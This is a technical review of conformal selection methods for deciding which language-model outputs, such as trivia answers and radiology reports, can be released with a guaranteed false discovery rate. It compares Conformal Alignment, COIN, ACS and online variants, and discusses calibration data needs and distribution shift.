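A much simpler approach would be to treat the model's self-evaluation score as an accurate probability. If the target error rate is 10%, the user releases every answer that the model rates at least 90% likely to be true. Gui and colleagues tested this baseline on both question sets. It exceeded the error limit, and on CoQA it did so at every target. It released more errors than Conformal Alignment and also had less power, meaning it missed more of the correct answers.

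The baseline has two faults that need different remedies. The first is that its scores aren't calibrated, meaning they don't match how often answers are correct. Suppose a model gives every right answer a score of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.95. At a 10% target, the baseline would release all of them, but a cutoff of 0.97 would separate right from wrong. Choosing the cutoff from labelled data can fix this fault.

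Weak ranking is harder to fix. If a model gives every answer a score of 0.8 and 80% of the answers are right, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but no cutoff would withhold the wrong answers and keep the right ones.

The one-signal test separates these faults by putting self-evaluation through the full selection procedure. Calibration controlled the error rate, but power remained low, so self-evaluation must also have ranked outputs poorly. Lin and colleagues measured ranking directly with AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, which is 50% for a useless score. On TriviaQA, self-evaluation got 65% with LLaMA-2 and only 42% with OPT-13B, where wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The Deg score based on shared words got 87% and 91%, respectively.

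Later work on selective answering also treats the two problems separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses labelled answers to choose an uncertainty-score cutoff that limits the error rate. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching to a different uncertainty measure can raise the power of its calibrated method.

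Gui and colleagues also observe that LLaMA-2-13B-chat was more overconfident than OPT-13B, and suggest that more powerful models may tend to be more overconfident. Two models are too few to establish a trend. These two also differ in more than power, since only LLaMA-2-13B-chat had extra training for conversation.

### Confidence scores from newer models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that confidence scores still need calibration, and that whether they are too high or too low depends on the task. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) used GPT-4.1 to extract terms such as drug names and conditions from 1,000 US drug labels, and both GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick to extract findings and anatomy from 100 chest X-ray reports. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the words it wrote,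 rather than by asking it whether an answer was true.

GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels, as its extractions were right more often than its probabilities implied. The exception was the section on use in children, where it was overconfident and only 74% accurate. Both models were overconfident on the X-ray reports, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 15 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 8.5 for Llama-4-Maverick. A correction learned on drug labels would therefore worsen the overconfidence on X-ray reports.

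Shrestha and Kim then set cutoffs for a 10% error rate on the X-ray extractions. The cutoffs rejected 59% of GPT-4.1's extractions and 20% of Llama-4-Maverick's, though the two models had similar overall extraction scores. Part of the difference comes from GPT-4.1's higher initial error rate, about 20% compared with 15%, and they attribute the rest to how well the scores used for the cutoffs separate correct extractions from wrong ones. Of the accepted extractions, 12% to 13% were still wrong. Their rule picks a cutoff at which the error rate on the calibration data is within the target, without the +1 that Conformal Alignment includes for safety.

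More recent evidence on self-evaluation is less negative than the result with OPT-13B. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 uncertainty measures on question answering, using several language models to judge correctness. Self-evaluation, measured as P(true), was about average. It ranked in the top three in 25% of the tests, close to the 21% expected by chance, while a version of semantic entropy that adjusts for answer length ranked there in 56%. GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick both date from 2025, so these results may not carry over to current models.

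### Whether the labels favour shared words

Shared-word measures may also have succeeded on TriviaQA because the ROUGE-L label depends on shared words too. The label compares an answer's words with those in the reference, and the Jaccard measures compare them with those in the other answers, so a correct answer in unusual words would score badly on both.

An example from Lin and colleagues shows how this could happen. Asked how someone was travelling, a model gave ten answers, including "by foot", "on foot", "walking" and "with his legs". The reference was "he was walking". If "by foot" were the answer being labelled, it would get a 0 despite being correct, because it shares no words with the reference. Its degree confidence, when based on shared words, would be only 0.27, so that measure would appear to have correctly flagged an error. An entailment-based measure that treated the ten answers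 as equivalent would give "by foot" a high score, which the test would count as a mistake.

Random labelling errors would not have this effect. If a fraction $p$ of the labels is flipped at random, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the expected AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - 2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

With 10% of labels flipped, measures at 90% and 80% would fall to 82% and 74%, but their order would stay the same. Santilli and colleagues prove that labelling errors can distort the ranking when the errors and the uncertainty measure depend on the same feature of the answer. They demonstrate this for answer length. Counting an answer's words or characters competed well with real uncertainty measures under word-overlap labels, but came last when language models judged the answers.

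*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the choice of label can matter on TriviaQA. It compares ROUGE-L labels, using the same 0.3 cutoff, with labels from a language-model judge. For Mistral-7B, perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer is under the model's own probabilities, had an AUROC of 84% with ROUGE-L labels and 63% with the judge's. Semantic entropy fell only from 73% to 71%, so it outperformed perplexity only with the judge's labels. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced such gaps but didn't remove them. None of the measures compared uses Jaccard similarity, so the comparison doesn't test the suspected bias directly.

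The closest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who tested the same graph measures on TriviaQA with OPT-13B and LLaMA-2. They used GPT-3.5 to label the answers by meaning, so a correct answer could be worded differently from the reference answer. The table gives the AUROC of each measure.

| Measure | OPT-13B, shared words | OPT-13B, entailment | LLaMA-2, shared words | LLaMA-2, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
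| EigV | 85.2% | 86.1% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| Deg | 90.6% | 92.8% | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| Ecc | 89.4% | 92.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

Entailment did better in all six comparisons, the reverse of what Gui and colleagues found with ROUGE-L labels. A bias in those labels would explain the reversal, but other differences between the studies could contribute. Lin and colleagues averaged over all 20 answers and measured ranking across the whole range of scores, while Gui and colleagues labelled one answer and measured power at fixed error limits. GPT-3.5's labels could also be biased towards measures that compare meanings, though probably not by much on TriviaQA, where they matched human judgement on 97 of 99 answers.

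Shared-word measures also led on the X-ray reports, where the labels came from CheXbert, which compares findings and doesn't count shared words. So ROUGE-L labels can't fully explain why these measures did well, at least on reports. For TriviaQA, the labels' bias toward shared-word measures is inferred but unconfirmed. Researchers could test it by having people relabel the original answers and repeating the one-signal test. Until then, a user whose labels come from human readers has good reason to keep the entailment measures among the inputs and let the classifier weigh them.

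## How much labelled data was needed, and how many outputs were released

Gui and colleagues measured how many correct outputs the method could release at each target false discovery rate (FDR), and how many reference cases that took. They tried 19 targets, from 0.05 to 0.95, and averaged the results over 500 runs. Each run had 500 new cases and 100, 500 or 2,000 reference cases. They used 20% of the reference cases to tune settings in the signals, 50% to train the classifier and 30% for calibration.

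### Error rates and power

The average error rate stayed within the target on both question sets and on the X-ray reports. This was almost certain in advance, because every run drew the calibration cases and the new cases at random from the same pool. That makes the cases exchangeable, and the theorem then guarantees the limit, so a clear breach would have pointed to a mistake in the code. The more informative result is the power, which the theorem does not cover.

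On TriviaQA, power depended heavily on the language model. At α = 0.05, the method released almost none of OPT-13B's answers, while power with LLaMA-2-13B-chat was about 0.50. As α rose, the FDR levelled off at 0.5 for OPT-13B and never exceeded 0.25 for LLaMA-2.

These plateaus are the models' raw error rates. If the target is high enough, the method releases every answer, and the share of wrong answers in the release is then the share that the model gets wrong. The cutoff form of the rule shows when this happens. With the cutoff at the lowest score, the estimated FDR becomes

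$$\widehat{\text{FDR}} = \frac{1 + n_0}{n + 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration outputs and $n_0$ the number of wrong ones. If 37 of 150 calibration answers are wrong, the estimate is 38/151, or about 0.25, and any higher target releases everything. For LLaMA-2, the 14 targets from 0.30 upwards therefore reveal little about how well the method selects.

The raw error rate also helps explain the difference in power. At a 5% limit, the release must contain 19 right answers for each wrong one. OPT-13B starts with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so its right answers must pass the cutoff 19 times as often as its wrong ones. LLaMA-2 starts with three right answers for each wrong one, so its right answers need to pass only a little over six times as often. Poorer signals for OPT-13B are a less likely explanation, because in Lin and colleagues' tests the shared-word degree measure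 ranked its answers slightly better than LLaMA-2's.

Results from a newer model fit this pattern. Huang and colleagues, whose rule matches Conformal Alignment apart from random tie-breaking, report a power of 95.27% at a 5% limit. They used Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model from 2025, on the mathematics test MATH-500. Power this high partly depends on the model's accuracy, since a model wrong less than 5% of the time would reach 100% by releasing everything. On MATH-L5, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, their rule's average error rate was 4.72%, compared with 11.32% for the baseline method.

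### What reviewers would still have to check

The LLaMA-2 figures give a rough idea of the workload. With an error rate of 25%, about 375 of 500 answers are right. At a power of 0.50 and an FDR of 5%, the batch divides approximately as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 187 | 10 | 197 |
| Sent to people | 188 | 115 | 303 |
| All answers | 375 | 125 | 500 |

Reviewers would have about 39% fewer answers to check, and over 60% of those they did check would be right.

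Labelling the reference cases also takes work. If people had to label 500, and power stayed at 0.50, the work saved would exceed the labelling work after three batches. A user can reuse the same calibration set for later batches, and the limit still applies to each batch on average. But an unlucky calibration set could make the method too lenient in every batch.

Power was lower on the X-ray reports. Gui and colleagues plotted it as curves and gave no exact numbers. They suggest it was lower because writing reports is harder than answering trivia questions and because they fine-tuned the model on limited data. They expect a better report-writing model to increase power.

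### Whether a few hundred reference cases are enough

Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred reference cases are enough for fairly high power, and that 500 work well on all three datasets. Increasing the number of cases from 100 to 2,000 raised power only slightly, mostly at low targets, but made both power and the error rate vary less between runs.

Their analysis of very large samples helps explain why the gain was small. As the calibration set and the batch grow, power approaches

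$$\mathbb{P}(\hat A \ge t_\alpha \mid A = 1)$$

where $t_\alpha$ is the lowest cutoff at which no more than a share α of the outputs above it are wrong. This limit depends on the language model and the classifier. More reference cases can improve the classifier or locate the cutoff more precisely, but they can't make the language model more accurate. A logistic regression with 13 inputs doesn't need thousands of examples.

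The paper also bounds power for finite samples, but the bound is too loose to show how many cases are enough. It allows for sampling error of $\sqrt{\log(8/\delta)/(2n)}$ in the calibration data, where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. With 600 calibration cases and $\delta = 0.05$, that error is about 0.065, which is larger than the share of all answers that are both wrong and released in the workload example (0.02).

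Low targets create a further difficulty. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, and releasing $k$ of $m$ outputs requires one of at most $\alpha k/m$. Any release that isn't empty must therefore satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{m}{(n+1)\,\alpha}$$

The table gives the smallest possible release from 500 outputs.

| Reference cases | Calibration cases | α = 0.10 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
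| 100 | 30 | 162 | 323 | None possible |
| 500 | 150 | 34 | 67 | 332 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 9 | 17 | 84 |

With 100 reference cases and a 5% target, each run releases either at least 323 answers or none. An average power of 0.50 would then combine very large releases with empty ones. A larger batch doesn't help, because the minimum grows in proportion to the batch.

The 1% column matters because the paper's introduction uses the example of a release in which at least 99% of outputs are correct. With 500 reference cases, LLaMA-2 could meet that target only by releasing at least 332 answers, about 329 of them right. That would be 88% of its right answers, but even at the easier 5% target its power was only about 0.50. The reported TriviaQA results don't go below 5%, so they don't support the claim that a few hundred cases are enough at 1%. Lowering the minimum at 1% to 17 outputs would take about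 9,800 reference cases, split in the same way.

The minimum would be easier to meet with a more accurate model. If 485 of 500 outputs are right, releasing 332 of the 500 with about three errors is plausible. The minimum is most restrictive when the model is weak, the target is strict, and few outputs are safe to release.

Random tie-breaking removes the strict minimum. In Huang and colleagues' version, a new output that scores higher than every wrong calibration output gets a random p-value between zero and the old minimum, so the method can release one or two outputs. However, which of the top outputs it releases then depends partly on chance.

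### How to divide the reference cases

Cases used for training can't also be used for calibration, so the split affects both the classifier and the smallest possible p-value. Gui and colleagues recommend 20% for tuning and 30% to 50% for training, with the rest for calibration.

To test the effect of the tuning share, Ren and coauthors kept training at 30% of 2,000 cases and raised tuning from 20% to 40% and 60%. Power on the question sets tended to fall slightly, because more tuning left fewer cases for calibration. On X-rays, the results became less stable. They then fixed tuning at 20% and tried training shares of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. On the question sets, power was slightly lower at 10% and 70% than at 30% and 50%. On X-rays, results were similar at 10%, 30% and 50% but less stable at 70%.

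With only 100 X-ray cases, the method did poorly when 10% of them were used for training, which gave the classifier ten examples. It also did poorly at 70%, which left ten cases for calibration. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/11, so the method can't release anything at a target below about 9%.

The lower end of the recommended range is probably better for strict targets. With 500 reference cases and a 5% target, training on 30% instead of 50% raises the number of calibration cases from 150 to 250. The smallest possible release then falls from 67 outputs to 40.

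### Using the same labels twice

*ACS*, a 2025 follow-up by Gui, Yash Nair and colleagues, can use calibration labels for training without losing the error limit. As it screens out the lowest-scoring outputs, it can add the label of each discarded calibration case to the training data, refit the classifier and reorder the remaining outputs.

The limit still holds because the classifier has no information about which of the remaining cases are new outputs and which are wrong calibration outputs. Every wrong output still in the pool is therefore equally likely to be discarded next, whether it is new or from the calibration set. The number of wrong calibration outputs left can still be used to estimate the number of wrong new ones.

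The researchers tested ACS on the same question sets and X-ray reports, with 1,000 new cases and 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled ones. ACS had more power than the original method, especially with 100 labelled cases and with XGBoost, which needs more training data than logistic regression. A version that also learns from experts' new labels for discarded outputs had even more power. That version suits a hospital where radiologists review the withheld reports anyway, but they would have to label reports while the selection was still running.

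The comparison probably overstates how much ACS improves on a well-designed version of the original method. Both methods started with a classifier trained on 10% of the labelled cases, below the 30% to 50% that the first paper recommends. With 100 labelled cases, the classifier started with ten training examples, and ACS could add more but the original method could not.

### Limits on the average and limits for a single deployment

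COIN, the method by Wang and colleagues, aims to choose a cutoff whose true error rate is below α with 95% probability. This is stricter than limiting the average error rate, and closer to what a user with only one calibration set wants.

For each possible cutoff, COIN counts the accepted calibration answers and the errors among them. It then calculates a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still occur at least 5% of the time. COIN uses the most lenient cutoff whose bound is within the limit.

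This stronger assurance requires more calibration data. If $k$ calibration answers score above the cutoff and none is wrong, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$, which falls below 5% only when $k$ reaches 59. Conformal Alignment can release outputs at a 5% target with about 20 error-free calibration answers above the cutoff.

COIN should therefore release fewer answers if both methods use equally good scores. But *COIN*'s 2025 preprint reports up to 0.4 more power than Conformal Alignment on TriviaQA, at a limit of 0.19. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it reports a power of 0.85 with Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct at a limit of 0.15, 0.36 higher than Conformal Alignment. Wang and colleagues published the method at the AAAI conference in March 2026.

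The scoring in the preprint favours COIN. Wang and colleagues averaged power over 100 runs, but counted a run's power as zero if its error rate on the test data exceeded the limit. A method that controls only the average error rate will exceed the limit in some runs, and often if its average is close to the limit. If such a method releases 80% of the right answers in every run but exceeds the limit in half of them, its reported power is 0.40. This scoring makes sense for a user who needs every deployment to stay within the limit, but it doesn't show that Conformal Alignment releases fewer right answers on average.

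COIN has the advantage that it can use every labelled case for calibration, because it applies an uncertainty measure directly instead of training a classifier.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a better idea of how many answers are lost to high-probability control. On CoQA, with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its method kept 46.2% of all answers at an error limit of 15%, and 14.3% of those were wrong on average. A baseline with a high-probability bound based on Hoeffding's inequality kept about six percentage points fewer. That bound is usually looser than COIN's, so COIN may lose fewer answers. The paper's own method guarantees its limit only as the calibration set becomes very large.

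Wang and colleagues also object that Conformal Alignment is slow because it compares every new output with the whole calibration set. The equivalent cutoff rule avoids those comparisons. A program can sort the calibration and new scores once and then find the cutoff in one pass, which takes far less time than generating 20 answers to each question. COIN still has a practical advantage, because its cutoff is fixed in advance and can be applied to each answer immediately, while Conformal Alignment makes the user wait until the batch is complete.

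### When cases arrive one at a time

Repeating the batch procedure after each new case doesn't solve this problem, because it can withdraw earlier releases, and a hospital can't withdraw a report that a doctor has already acted on. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a 10% target. The first output has a p-value of 0.1, just low enough for release. The second has a p-value of 0.2. With two outputs, the limits are 0.05 for the smaller p-value and 0.10 for the larger, so neither output qualifies.

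Their method, OCS-ARC, gives the output at position $j$ a weight $\gamma_j$, and the weights add up to at most 1. It releases every output with

$$p_j \le k\,\alpha\,\gamma_j$$

where $k$ is the largest number for which at least $k$ outputs qualify. As more cases arrive, $k$ can rise but never fall, so a release is permanent and a withheld output can still be released later. With the default weights, $\gamma_j$ falls from 0.01 for the first output to about 0.0014 for the 200th. Later outputs therefore need stronger evidence unless the method has already released many others.

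Liu and colleagues tested OCS-ARC on TriviaQA and CoQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat, using 400 cases for training, 400 for calibration and 200 new ones. On TriviaQA, the average error rate was within every target after 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions.

*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback on whether earlier releases were right, which OCS-ARC doesn't receive. Each decision uses up part of an error budget, and if a later check shows that the output was right, the method returns that part for future decisions. The feedback may arrive late or cover only released outputs. For conformal p-values, the method controls the ratio of expected wrong releases to expected releases, rather than the FDR itself.

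### When new cases come from another hospital

All the X-rays came from one collection, so the experiments can't show how well the method works at a hospital other than the one that supplied the calibration cases. Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee for their online version fails if the distribution changes.

The error rate among released reports could rise undetected, because the method has no labels for new reports. Suppose 2% of the calibration reports are both wrong and above the cutoff. If the method releases 200 of 500 reports from a new hospital, the user would expect ten of the released reports to be wrong, or 5%. But if the share at the new hospital is 5% instead of 2%, 25 will be wrong, or 12.5%. Radiologists could detect the increase by checking a random sample of the released reports.

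Jin and Candès extended conformal selection in 2023 to cases where the inputs change but their relationship to the labels stays the same. Their version gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This could help if the second hospital has older patients or different scanners. It wouldn't be enough if radiologists there describe the same findings differently, because the labels depend on their reports. Huang and colleagues report that their method held up in a test with shifted data, but that test used other tasks, so it is weak evidence that the method would hold up on X-rays.

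Recalibrating with reports from the new hospital is safer. Its archive should already contain X-rays with radiologists' reports, so collecting a few hundred reference cases may require little new work from doctors. The cases should be recent, since a new scanner or a change in the patients can break exchangeability even within one hospital.
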